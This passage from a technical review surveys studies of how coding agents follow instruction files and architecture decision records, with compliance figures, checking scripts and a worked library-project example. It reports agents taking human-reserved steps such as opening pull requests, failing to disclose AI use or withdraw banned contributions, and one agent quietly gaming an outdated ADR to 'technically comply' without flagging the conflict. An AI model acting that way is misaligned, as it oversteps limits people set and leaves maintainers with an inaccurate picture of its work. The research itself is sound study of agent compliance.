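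The two trials measured different things, so a prohibition could still raise success more than positive advice even if agents follow it less often. The library project's line in AGENTS.md combines both forms, forbidding an import and giving the agent an alternative.

### Why instruction files keep growing

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended up with 39. Developers rarely removed single instructions. About two-thirds of all removals happened in rewrites that cut at least three-quarters of a file. After these rewrites, the file grew again, faster than before.

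The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. The opposite should happen if instructions were deleted mainly because they had gone out of date. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added a rule and then not daring to remove it. Testing whether a rule is still needed is hard because two rules may guard against the same mistake, in which case removing one does no harm unless the other is removed too. A complete test of 39 instructions would have to try all of the roughly 550 billion combinations.

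A written reason would make the decision easier, but Chakrabarti found that only 0.9% of instructions had one. Zarzycki's census implies that about a quarter of directives have one, probably because Zarzycki counted any stated reason, while Chakrabarti looked for the original motive.

Chakrabarti tested whether recording the reasons for instructions helps. One model maintained a list of instructions for a second model, which wrote short texts. The texts had to meet hidden requirements, such as using a certain word exactly five times, and the maintainer received only vague reports of what had failed. In one version, the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction describing the failure that prompted it, the suspected cause and how well the instruction had worked since. Later maintainers read these comments, but the writing model never saw them.

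After 51 rounds, the list without comments was 211.3% longer than a reference list, and the list with comments was 1.4% longer. The texts met 44.0% of the hidden requirements with either list. The reasons in the comments kept the list short here but did not improve compliance.

A small test on 11 real instruction files did find a difference in compliance. Claude Opus 5.5 reconstructed the missing reasons from each project's history, and Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned each file with or without them. Other models judged compliance in 680 pairs of a task and an instruction. Compliance was 42.1% with the original files, 44.2% after pruning with the reasons, and 37.6% after pruning without them. Most of the gap between the two pruned versions therefore came from the drop in compliance after pruning without reasons. Pruning with reasons raised compliance by only about two points over the original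 files.

These comments were for whoever maintains the file. Giving an agent the reason for a rule may not make it more likely to comply. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Opus 5 complied with 77.2% of direct instructions that came with a reason, almost the same rate as without one. Sonnet 5 complied less often when a reason was given, and gpt-oss-120b complied more often. A team could therefore keep its reasons in an ADR that the harness doesn't load, as long as whoever edits the instruction file reads the ADR before deleting a rule.

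## Compliance with instruction files in 6,541 real commits

In most of the controlled trials, researchers chose both the rules and the tasks. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) instead took instructions that developers had written for their own projects and checked whether agents followed them in real commits (saved sets of changes). On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits in which the researchers could check it. But few instructions were near that average, since agents followed 54.4% of them in every such commit and 37.3% in none.

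Voria and colleagues took the instruction files from a collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues assembled, and the commits from AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. They matched each commit to the version of the instruction file in the repository at the time, and kept only commits they could attribute to an agent with high confidence. This left 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits in 268 repositories. The median commit changed one file.

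The study appeared in November 2026, but its commits come from a dataset with a cutoff of 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*), so the results describe agents from mid-2025 or earlier.

### From 14,902 candidates to 2,053 tested instructions

A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, read the files and listed everything that might be an instruction. It then applied three criteria. An instruction is explicit if it is stated directly, actionable if it describes something concrete that an agent can do, and observable if the changed files show whether the agent did it. "Run the linter before committing" is explicit and actionable, but the changed files don't show whether anyone ran the linter.

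| Stage | Instructions | Share of candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | 100.0 |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3 |
| Explicit and actionable | 8,726 | 58.6 |
| Explicit, actionable and observable | 6,552 | 44.0 |
| With an accepted script to check them | 4,123 | 27.7 |
| With at least one commit to check | 2,053 | 13.8 |

The compliance figures therefore cover about one in seven candidate instructions and leave out most instructions about process. The number of instructions on building and running the software fell from 767 to 189 when the model applied the observability criterion.

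One researcher checked the model's output for 84 file versions. The model had missed only one instruction, but it had counted too many as observable. In this sample, 585 of 2,114 genuine instructions met all three criteria, a much lower share than in the full set, so the full-set count of 6,552 is probably too high.

The 14,902 instructions also include repeats, because Voria and colleagues treated every edited version of a file as new and don't report merging unchanged lines. A line that stayed the same through four edits would count five times, which gives more weight to projects that edit their files often.

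### How an instruction becomes a script

The researchers generated a separate script for each instruction because instructions on the same topic often set different requirements. For example, one might require camelCase for method names, another PascalCase for type names and a third snake_case for filenames.

Suppose the library project's AGENTS.md had been in the study. From the line about `psycopg`, the first model would write a description of what to look for, such as "No Python file outside `db/` that the commit adds or changes imports `psycopg`." A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, would turn this description into ten candidate scripts. One of them might be:

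```python
def complies(commit):
    for path, text in commit["files_after"].items():
        if path.endswith(".py") and not path.startswith("db/"):
            if "import psycopg" in text:
                return False
    return True
```

A script receives the changed files before and after the commit, the commit message and the branch name. It returns true or false.

The second model also writes ten test pairs for each instruction, each with one invented commit that follows the instruction and one that breaks it. A good script tells the two apart. The model may also misunderstand the instruction when it writes the tests, so the researchers accept a script only if it passes at least two of the ten pairs and at least one other script passes 60% or more of the same pairs.

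For the `db/` rule, the three best scripts might do this:

| Script | Pairs passed | Overlap with script A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 9 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| C | 2, 8 | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The study would accept script A because it passes the most pairs and its results match script B's often enough. Without script B, the study would drop the instruction.

These conditions are lenient enough that two scripts would meet them by passing the same two pairs and failing the other eight. Voria and colleagues first required scripts to agree exactly, but in a pilot, almost no instructions had an accepted script under that rule. In the full run, all ten scripts agreed for 20.0% of the accepted instructions, and only two agreed for 14.3%.

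Each accepted script then runs only on commits that change a relevant type of file, as inferred from the test pairs. For the `db/` rule, that would probably mean any commit that changes a Python file. Half of the accepted scripts had no suitable commit to run on. The other 2,053 produced 18,594 verdicts.

### Always or never

Agents followed 1,116 of the tested instructions in every applicable commit and 766 in none. The remaining 171 (8.3%) fell in between. The median compliance rate was therefore 100%, compared with a mean of 59.8%.

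Part of this split comes from a lack of evidence. The median instruction had only three applicable commits, and 540 instructions had just one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. To see how strong this effect is, suppose agents follow every instruction in 60% of commits, independently each time. Out of 100 such instructions, the expected results are:

| Commits per instruction | Always followed | Sometimes followed | Never followed |
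|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 22 | 72 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 91 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With few commits, some instructions look as if agents always or never follow them, although all 100 are exactly alike.

To test whether the small number of commits per instruction explains this split, Voria and colleagues excluded the instructions with the fewest applicable commits. Of the 1,144 instructions with at least three applicable commits, 87.3% still had a rate of 0% or 100%, as did 86.2% of the 819 with at least five. In the invented example, only about 9% of instructions with five commits would have a rate of 0% or 100%, so the small number of commits cannot be the main cause of the split.

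The researchers conclude that instruction files have an all-or-nothing effect rather than a gradual one. But their check supports this only if the verdicts on different commits are independent, and often they are not. A faulty script can give the same wrong verdict on every commit, however many there are. The scripts also evaluate the final state of each changed file, including code that predates the commit. If `reports/monthly.py` already imported `psycopg`, five agent commits that each fixed a typo in it would add five violations. The compliance rate therefore doesn't measure how often commits introduce new violations.

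Agents can certainly follow a rule some of the time, as they did with the `// @tracked` comment in McMillan's trial.

Even if faulty scripts exaggerate the split, a reviewer who finds that agents follow three rules has learned little about whether they follow the others in the file.

### Architectural instructions

Architecture had one of the lowest compliance rates, but the figure rests on only 40 instructions. The table compares it with the three largest categories and with development process, which covers matters such as commit messages and branches:

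| Category | Explicit and actionable | Also observable | With a script | Tested | Mean compliance (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 3,738 | 3,279 | 2,008 | 1,022 | 63.6 | 100.0 |
| Testing | 1,231 | 927 | 626 | 270 | 49.2 | 37.5 |
| Documentation | 952 | 810 | 505 | 340 | 60.2 | 100.0 |
| Development process | 373 | 221 | 130 | 50 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Architecture | 152 | 131 | 95 | 40 | 38.2 | 0.0 |
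| All 19 categories | 8,726 | 6,552 | 4,123 | 2,053 | 59.8 | 100.0 |

A median of 0% means that agents never followed at least 21 of the 40 architectural instructions in the commits checked.

The number is small partly because Voria and colleagues left out text that only describes the system. Each instruction also has only one label, so some architectural rules may be in the implementation category instead. The `db/` rule, for example, could easily fit either category.

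Architecture did not differ significantly from any other category. The researchers made 153 comparisons, one for every pair of 18 categories, and corrected for the risk that some would look significant by chance. With this correction, a comparison needs a p-value below about 0.0003 to count as significant. They attribute the lack of significance for architecture to the number of comparisons, so the gap may well be real. A study planned from the start to compare architecture with implementation details could have used a much less strict threshold.

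Agents followed implementation details more often than testing instructions, and this was the only difference between categories that remained significant among instructions with at least three commits. The low compliance rate for development process instructions differed significantly from the rates for three other categories only in the full sample.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how well the architecture scripts match their instructions. The researchers checked 94 accepted scripts for this, but they sampled in proportion to the size of each category, so only about two of the 94 would have concerned architecture.

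These scripts in particular may misjudge commits. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues cite an architectural instruction, from a browser extension that downloads videos, that "Business logic should reside in `src/core`" and that new features belong in a certain subfolder there. To check this, a script would have to determine whether a commit adds a feature and whether its code is business logic. A simple script might instead require every commit to change that subfolder, which would count a correct fix to a button as a violation. Several such scripts among the 40 would lower the average considerably.

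The 38.2% figure is therefore weak evidence that agents ignore architectural instructions. It is a reason to test compliance with better checks, preferably on dependency rules, which a program can check by reading the imports.

### Copilot, Claude Code and Codex

Compliance was higher for GitHub Copilot than for the other two agents in the study:

| Agent | Instructions tested | Mean compliance (%) | Median (%) |
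|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Code | 799 | 52.2 | 66.7 |
| Codex | 117 | 51.2 | 100.0 |

The gap between Copilot and Claude Code is small, but it remained significant among instructions with at least three commits and among those with at least five. If you picked one instruction at random from each agent's files, Copilot's would have the higher compliance rate 15 percentage points more often than Claude Code's. The gap between Copilot and Codex was significant only in the full sample, and just 22 Codex instructions met the strictest threshold.

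The agents worked in different repositories with different instructions, so the gap may have little to do with the agents. Voria and colleagues did not adjust for the kinds of instruction in each agent's files. If Claude Code's files had more instructions about testing and fewer about code style, its average would be lower even if it followed each kind as often as the other agents did.

The projects also differ. In the collection the files came from, repositories with Copilot instructions had a median of 96 stars, compared with 51 for Claude Code. They were also older when they adopted the file, at 1,568 days on average compared with 995. An agent working in an older project has more existing code to imitate, which could raise compliance whether or not the agent uses the file.

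In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) analyzed pull requests from AIDev and found that differences between repositories explained about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed, even after adjusting for the agent and the size of the change. Waiting time is a different outcome from compliance, but both depend on how a project works.

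Copilot's work is also easier to identify because Copilot acts through its own bot account, as Russo notes, while Codex and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A commit that names Claude as co-author may contain the developer's own edits, and a script can't separate those edits from Claude's.

The results are for products and aren't broken down by the model each was running, so they are a poor guide to choosing an agent now. Newer models can still have the same problem. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Claude Sonnet 5 fully followed a simple rule about comments in only 17.3% to 71.6% of sessions, depending on the wording.

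### Errors in both directions

Some of the scripts make agents look more compliant than they are. Of the 4,123 accepted scripts, 62.3% return true for a commit that touches no relevant files. The example script for the `db/` rule searches for a forbidden import, so it would also return true for a commit that only edits the README.

The study runs scripts only on commits with a relevant file type, which excludes the most clearly irrelevant commits but not all of them. A commit that corrects a page title in `routes/members.py` changes a Python file, so it would count as following the `db/` rule even though the agent had no reason to touch the database. An instruction with many such commits could reach 100% compliance without ever affecting an agent's decision.

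The researchers read 94 scripts and judged that 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented the instruction they were written to check. The most common error was to treat an example as a requirement, which made the script too strict. If the library project's AGENTS.md told agents to call functions from `db/`, "such as `overdue_loans()`", a script might require that exact function in every changed file. A page that lists new books would then fail the check, even if it used the right function from `db/`.

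If the same error rate holds for the tested instructions, about 590 of the 2,053 compliance rates come from scripts that measure something other than the instruction. That is large compared with the 766 instructions that agents supposedly never followed. Some of those 766 results probably come from bad scripts, but nobody has checked how many.

The true average could be above or below 59.8%. Scripts that pass by default understate non-compliance and strict scripts overstate it, and Voria and colleagues say they can't quantify the net effect. At one point they call the reported non-compliance a floor, but this accounts only for the scripts that pass by default.

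The error rate also matters if a project wants to enforce its rules with generated scripts. The researchers recommend having a person review such scripts before using them.

### No commits without the instruction

The study didn't compare these commits with commits made without the instruction, so even with perfect scripts it couldn't show that the instruction made a difference. An agent that writes Java will normally use camelCase for method names with or without an instruction, because that is the Java convention. Such an instruction could be among the 54.4% that agents always followed and still have no effect. McMillan's trial could rule this out, because agents never wrote the `// @tracked` comment without the file.

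An instruction can meet Voria and colleagues' three criteria (explicit, actionable and observable) and still be common practice, as their own example of camelCase method names shows. This weakens their argument that the criteria favour project-specific instructions over general good practice and so make other explanations for compliance less likely.

The history of the instruction files might allow a partial comparison. If a developer added a rule in March, a researcher could run the script for that rule on the agent's commits from February and April. Higher compliance in April would suggest that the rule had an effect, but it would not prove it, because developers often add a rule just after an agent has made the mistake it addresses, and the next few commits might have been better anyway.

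## Architecture decision records: finding them, following them and detecting violations

Harnesses do not normally load architecture decision records (ADRs), so an agent has to open them itself. Nygard's format dates from 2011, but ADRs are still rare in open source. For a study published in 2023, Buchgeher and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for Markdown files that contained the word "decision" and had "arch", "adr", "design" or "decision" in their path. Removing false matches by hand left 921 repositories. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of these had no more than five records. The data date from January 2022 and the use of ADRs was growing, so the number of repositories is probably higher now. Even so, it is far smaller than the roughly 719,000 repositories in which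 Sharma found an AGENTS.md file at the root.

### Whether agents open files that the harness does not load

The closest evidence comes from contribution policies, which, like decision records, an agent often has to open for itself. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) chose 106 issues from 49 repositories with written rules on AI contributions. Depending on the repository, the rules ban AI contributions, require contributors to disclose AI use, require certain checks, or reserve a step for a human. Each agent received an issue and a copy of the repository, and had to deliver commits and a pull request description.

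In 19 of the tasks, the rule was in a file that the harness loads. In the other tasks, agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Yang and colleagues also report that in 242 of 248 violations (97.6%), the agent had never opened the file. This doesn't show that reading it would have prevented the violations, because agents left the file unopened in 96.5% of all these runs anyway. Changes to AGENTS.md provide a better test. In one version, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to comply with the repository's AI contribution policy. In another, they quoted the rule itself. Where the rule required disclosure, these are the percentages of runs in which the agent truthfully disclosed its use of AI:

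| Agent | No addition | Reminder | Rule quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23 | 14 | 20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 31 | 60 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 | 60 | 76 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 37 | 77 |

Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents, and the reminder helped two at most. Each figure comes from about 30 runs, so small differences mean little. For rules that required checks, neither the quote nor the reminder made much difference.

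In the library project, a line such as "Follow the ADRs in `doc/arch/`" would resemble the reminder, and the existing line about `psycopg` the quoted rule. Agents may still open ADRs more often than contribution policies, because they can come across an ADR while searching for code. For example, a search for `db/` would find ADR 4, although a search for `psycopg` would miss it because the record only mentions "the database client".

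Telling agents to read a document doesn't always work either. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check, and gave agents 500 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified. In one setting, the prompt gave the web address of the project's policy documents and told the agent to look at them before starting. Agents tried to fetch a document in 28.9% of runs and received policy text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output, others because the agent mishandled the response. In the other setting, the prompt told agents to read a local file that listed the rules, and they opened it in 91.6% of runs.

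These are the results for the OpenHands harness. Compliance is the percentage of applicable rules that the agent followed:

| Model | Runs that retrieved web policy (%) | Compliance, web address | Runs that opened local file (%) | Compliance, local file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.2 | 55.3 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0 | 56.3 | 98.6 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.6 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 71.2 |
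| Kimi K2.5 | 0.6 | 57.2 | 91.4 | 62.4 |

Compliance was 5 to 12 points higher with the local file, but agents still broke about a third of the rules. In the web setting, GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved policy text most often yet had the lowest compliance, so much of the measured compliance probably reflects a model's default behavior.

The results by subject support this. In mini-SWE-agent, compliance with commit conventions rose from 59.9% to 87.0% with the local file. Compliance with rules on language and framework style, which models mostly followed without the file, rose only from 84.0% to 85.1%. Written rules therefore seem to help most where a project's choice is hard to guess. This could apply to many ADRs, although Dang and colleagues had no separate category for architecture.

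The local file was also clearer than the web pages because it stated each rule separately, in 12 words on average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. An agent could easily reach a folder of ADRs, but each decision is a page or two long, and the agent would have to work out which ones apply to its task.

### Whether design documents help once the model has them

*Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026) tested a workflow in which a model writes an implementation plan from the requirements and an architecture document, then generates the code under human oversight. The case study was a ReAct-style agent, a program in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Over three experiments, the architecture document substantially improved conformance to the design, and the plan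 further improved functional correctness and modularity.

This supports giving a model the design before it starts coding. But the experiments used one case study and checked functional correctness on only one main use case. A human also supervised the work. An architecture document describes a whole system, while an ADR covers one decision. So the results don't show how an unsupervised agent would use a single record when changing an old codebase.

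Canedo's experiment with five specification formats included ADRs. Three of the ADRs gave reasons for using an event bus, letting each service own its data, and avoiding frameworks. But the prose version gave the same reasons in ordinary paragraphs, so the comparison can't show what effect the reasons had.

One problem in that experiment suggests how an ADR might help. When a user commented on a task, the notification service needed the task's assignee, but a rule barred the comment service from requesting it from the task service and offered no alternative. In the best runs with diagrams and ADRs, the agent had the router pass along the missing information and referred to the ADRs in its code comments. With prose, agents improvised workarounds or silently broke the rule. This is only an illustration, because each format had too few runs to provide evidence of an effect.

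### The missing trial

There seems to be no published trial that gives agents an ADR for an existing codebase and measures whether their changes conform to it. Such a trial could use the library project and ask for a monthly report that needs a new database query. Agents would attempt the same task under five conditions:

| Condition | Record of the `db/` rule |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | ADR 4 in `doc/arch/`, not mentioned anywhere else |
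| C | ADR 4 in `doc/arch/`, and a line in AGENTS.md telling agents to read the ADRs |
| D | The one-line rule in AGENTS.md, without the ADR |
| E | The full text of ADR 4 in AGENTS.md |

A program would check the imports, and the transcripts would show whether the agent had opened the ADR. Comparing A and B would show whether an ADR helps when agents have to find it themselves. If agents did much better in E than in C, the main problem would be that they don't open the file. Comparing D and E would show what the rest of the record adds to the rule. The trial would need many decisions from several projects, with repeated runs, because agents might follow any one rule by chance or habit.

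It should also include tasks where an agent could follow the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose, as with the general `run(sql)` function in `db/`. The context section of ADR 4 explains that scattered queries were the original problem, so an agent that had read it might avoid writing such a function. A reason could be more useful here than in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, where adding one to a direct instruction barely changed Opus 5's compliance.

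### When the record is obsolete

*Lore* (2026) criticises ADRs because people have to maintain them separately from the code, and the records routinely go out of date. It proposes storing smaller implementation decisions in commit messages, which stay attached to the changes they explain. But a commit message can describe a decision the team has since reversed, and an agent has to search the history to find the message.

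Following an outdated record can make the code worse. In *Coding agents love decision records*, a developer describes an agent that kept an outdated storage abstraction throughout a new feature because an ADR still called it mandatory. The agent added another layer so that the feature would technically comply, and didn't point out the conflict. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

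In AGENTS.md, the developer now instructs agents to treat accepted ADRs as binding, proposed ones as context and superseded ones as history. If a task conflicts with an accepted ADR, the agent should stop and discuss which of the two to change. The developer also instructs agents to keep the records short. When the developer let agents update ADRs, the agents tended to add an explanation of every amendment, which made the text hard for people to read.

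Agents may not stop when told to. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, some rules reserved a step for a human, such as opening the pull request. No agent left that step to a human unprompted. After a message naming the rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 3 of 9 runs, and the other three agents never did. Agents also often failed to withdraw contributions that a repository bans. After a message naming the rule, GPT-5.5 withdrew none of 30 and Sonnet 4.6 withdrew 7 of 30.

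These messages arrived after the agent had done the work, so complying meant undoing it. An instruction that the agent reads at the start might work better. The conflict was also different, because the user had asked for a contribution that the project didn't want, whereas the developer in the ADR example wanted the agent to raise the problem.

### Using language models to detect violations

Su and colleagues tested whether language models can tell if a project's code follows its ADRs. From Buchgeher and colleagues' 921 repositories, they selected large projects with long histories and records in a recognisable template, which left 980 ADRs in 109 repositories. They split records that contained several decisions, giving 1,471 decisions, and dropped those with a status such as rejected or superseded, leaving 1,317. They kept decisions marked "proposed", so a project could count as non-compliant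 for not following a decision that was only a proposal.

For each decision, a program retrieved the five code snippets whose meaning was closest to the text of the record. Marco-o1, a reasoning model with 7.6 billion parameters, read the decision, its context and consequences, and the snippets. It then chose one of three labels:

- Compliant: the snippets clearly show that the project follows the decision.
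- Not compliant: the snippets contradict the decision, or show no trace of it.
- Code insufficient: code can't settle the question, for example because the decision concerns costs or how a team works.

Three more models, Mistral-Nemo, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, received the same material and Marco-o1's answer, then gave their own verdicts. On average, two models chose the same label 83% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.724. Showing the three models Marco-o1's answer first may have increased agreement.

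Su and colleagues report agreement between the models of 48.7% for "compliant", 18.9% for "not compliant" and 15.7% for "code insufficient". These figures add up to the overall agreement of 83%, so each is a label's contribution to the total. A rarer label will normally contribute less even if the models agree on it just as often. The figures therefore don't by themselves show that the models agreed much less about violations than about compliance, as Su and colleagues conclude.

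Human experts checked a random sample of 305 decisions. Marco-o1 was right in 91.1% of them, Qwen3 in 90.4%, Mistral-Nemo in 85.2% and Llama in 82.9%. The published precision and recall figures make it possible to work out Marco-o1's answers in the sample:

| Experts' verdict | Marco-o1: compliant | Marco-o1: not compliant | Marco-o1: code insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant (179) | 179 | 0 | 0 |
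| Not compliant (65) | 5 | 57 | 3 |
| Code insufficient (61) | 15 | 4 | 42 |

Marco-o1 flagged 57 of the 65 non-compliant cases and raised four false alarms. In 20 of its 27 errors it answered "compliant", mostly for decisions that nobody could have judged from the code. By the same calculation, Qwen3 flagged 60 of the 65 cases but raised ten false alarms.

The experts reviewed the same input as the models, so these figures measure how well the models judged the snippets, not the whole repository. This difference matters most when an ADR prohibits something. For ADR 4, the five closest snippets would probably come from `db/`, where every file follows the rule. If `reports/monthly.py` imported `psycopg` but was not among the five, the model and the experts could both answer "compliant". A program that searches every file for the import would find it.

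Some of the 65 non-compliant cases may not be violations. They may be proposals that the project never carried out, or decisions implemented in code that the search didn't retrieve.

Su and colleagues also classified 92 cases from the sample in which models gave wrong answers:

| Kind of decision | Cases | What made it hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and deployment | 39 | Depends on tools such as Docker, Terraform or a cloud provider |
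| Principles and intentions | 24 | States a broad aim without clear requirements |
| Interaction between modules | 16 | Involves several steps or components |
| Conditional logic | 9 | Combines several conditions, such as rules for release branches |
| Dependence on context | 4 | Concerns resources or behaviour visible only at runtime |

The researchers attributed 41 of the errors to misreading the decision's meaning or logic, 26 to missing context, 17 to a lack of technical knowledge, and the remaining 8 to conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

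The paper concludes that models struggle most with infrastructure decisions. The counts alone don't establish this, because the paper doesn't give the number of decisions of each kind in the full sample. If infrastructure decisions made up 42% of the sample, they would be no harder than the rest.

The study may also have made these decisions harder to judge. It indexed only source files in common programming languages, such as `.py` and `.java` files, so it probably left out many of the configuration files that contain the evidence. A coding agent could open those files and search the whole repository, so the results for small models given five snippets are a poor guide to what newer agents could detect. But even a much stronger model would find little evidence in a repository for decisions about costs or team processes.

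## Checking 184 written dependency rules against the code and its history

If a decision is precise enough, a program can check it against every import in a project, whereas Su and colleagues gave their models five code snippets. Ghimire and Damian took 184 dependency rules from instruction files in open-source projects and turned each into such a check. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day they were written. New violations were rare after that, both in commits that agents visibly helped make and in other commits.

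### Reflexion models

Programmers were comparing designs with code long before coding agents existed. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995) observed in *Software Reflexion Models* that engineers' box-and-arrow sketches of a system are almost always inaccurate. Their method needs three inputs. An engineer draws a high-level model of the system's parts and the dependencies they expect between them. A tool extracts a source model from the code, such as a list of all imports or function calls. The engineer also writes a mapping that assigns files to parts.

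A program then uses the mapping to translate each import into a dependency between two parts, and compares the result with the engineer's model:

```
E = dependencies the engineer expects
F = dependencies found in the code

convergences = E ∩ F    (expected and found)
divergences  = F \ E    (found but not expected)
absences     = E \ F    (expected but not found)
```

In the library project, an engineer would expect `routes/` and `reports/` to depend on `db/`, and `db/` to depend on `psycopg`. Suppose `reports/monthly.py` imports `psycopg` directly and no other report uses the database:

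| Dependency | Expected? | Imports found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `routes/` → `db/` | yes | 1 | convergence |
| `db/` → `psycopg` | yes | 1 | convergence |
| `reports/` → `psycopg` | no | 1 | divergence |
| `reports/` → `db/` | yes | 0 | absence |

A divergence between the model and the code doesn't show which of them should change. In one of Murphy and colleagues' cases, a developer who knew other Unix systems drew a model of how NetBSD, an operating system of about 250,000 lines, should manage memory. Comparing the model with the code revealed unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, a part of the memory system. The developer concluded that these calls belonged to optimisations in the file system, so the model was incomplete. In another case, the method found calls that violated the layering of a program-restructuring tool.

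A dependency rule corresponds to a small part of such a model. The `db/` rule forbids `reports/` from importing `psycopg` but doesn't require it to use `db/`, so checking the rule would find the divergence but not the absence. A set of rules also permits everything it doesn't forbid, while a reflexion model flags every dependency in the code that the engineer left out of the model. Checking rules is practical for hundreds of unfamiliar projects because nobody has to draw the whole system first.

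### From a sentence to an import check

Ghimire and Damian analysed 3,346 software projects with instruction files from a dataset that Galster and colleagues had collected in early 2026. They used a keyword filter to select 1,645 sentences from the files, based on words such as "never" or "only" near "import" or "depend on". Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the dependency rules among these sentences and rewrote each rule in a fixed structure. Ghimire reviewed every structured rule and corrected or rejected it where necessary.

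Of the 1,645 sentences, 357 stated a dependency rule, and 176 of those were specific enough to check. Many of the others named parts of the system that nobody could match to folders. Some of the 176 sentences contained more than one rule, which brought the total to 184 rules from 115 projects. Only about 3% of the projects had a rule that this method could check, although architecture is one of the most common subjects in instruction files.

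The line about `psycopg` in the library project's AGENTS.md would pass the filter because it contains "only" and "import". Its structured form might be:

```
Applies to:  all folders
Exempt:      db/
Forbidden:   psycopg (external library)
```

Eight of the 184 rules work like this one, allowing an import only from certain places. The other 176 forbid an import outright. Of all 184 rules, 126 concern imports between parts of the same project, and 58 concern external libraries.

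The import checker is an ordinary program, so its result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. It reads the import statements in each source file and works out which folder or library each one refers to. It would flag both `import psycopg` and `from psycopg import connect` in `reports/monthly.py`. It skips tests, examples and scripts, because developers usually write dependency rules for production code.

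Ghimire and Damian ran the checker on the commit that added each rule and on the last commit in the dataset. They also examined every commit in between that changed a file the rule covers. They call these exposed commits. A commit adds a break if it adds a forbidden import, and repairs a break if it removes one. Moving a forbidden import between files counts as neither.

The history of the `db/` rule might look like this:

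| Commit | Change | Exposed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the rule to AGENTS.md, while `reports/yearly.py` already imports `psycopg` | | Broken when written |
| 2 | Corrects a page title in `routes/members.py` | yes | No change |
| 3 | Adds a query to `db/loans.py` | no, `db/` is exempt | Not counted |
| 4 | Adds `reports/monthly.py`, which imports `psycopg` | yes | New break |
| 5 | Renames `reports/monthly.py` | yes | No change |
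| 6 | Makes `reports/yearly.py` call `db/` instead | yes | Repair |

One of the four exposed commits adds a break, a rate of 25%. Unlike Voria and colleagues' scripts, this method doesn't count the old import in `reports/yearly.py` against later commits that edit the file.

A person then has to confirm each break. Suppose the library project's lint configuration lets a `migrations/` folder import `psycopg`, but AGENTS.md doesn't mention the exception. The checker would report a break even though the team allows the import. The checker flagged 51 rules as already broken when they were written, and Ghimire rejected 18 of those findings, mostly because the check did not match what the rule's author meant. A second reviewer, who could see Ghimire's labels, agreed with 49 of the 51.

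### Rules that were broken when written

The checker found that 129 of the 184 rules held throughout, 51 were broken from the start, and four held at first but were broken later. The 18% figure is the 33 confirmed cases among those 51 as a share of all 184 rules.

The true share of broken rules is probably higher, because the checker also misses some breaks. Ghimire and Damian checked the code by hand against 40 of the 129 rules that seemed to hold and found that five were broken. If the same proportion applied to all 129, about 16 more rules would be broken, for a total of 49 (27%). This estimate is rough because the sample was small.

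In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every forbidden import was older than the project's first instruction file, so the code usually broke the rule before it was written, and nobody had ignored it. Agents' mistakes in writing rules are also unlikely to be the main cause of the violations, since 24 of the 33 rules came from commits with no trace of an agent.

Several of the broken rules describe a migration. These examples show how many forbidden imports the checker found when someone wrote the rule and at the last commit in the dataset:

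| Rule, in short | Language | When written | Last commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't import Material UI, which the project is removing | TypeScript | 132 | 74 |
| No `encoding/json` in business code | Go | 107 | 107 |
| `hopsworks_common` must not import `hsfs` or `hsml` | Python | 127 | 124 |
| `pwndbg/dbg_mod/` must never import `aglib` | Python | 30 | 31 |
| Use Norito, never `serde_json` | Rust | 24 | 24 |
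| No dependencies on the old `pkg/og/` folder | Go | 21 | 21 |

All six rules were broken at both points, but the first project had removed 44% of its forbidden imports. Counting forbidden imports therefore measures drift better than recording only whether a rule holds. The median project history covered only 67 days after the first instruction file appeared, so an unchanged count doesn't mean a team had given up.

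### Descriptions and goals

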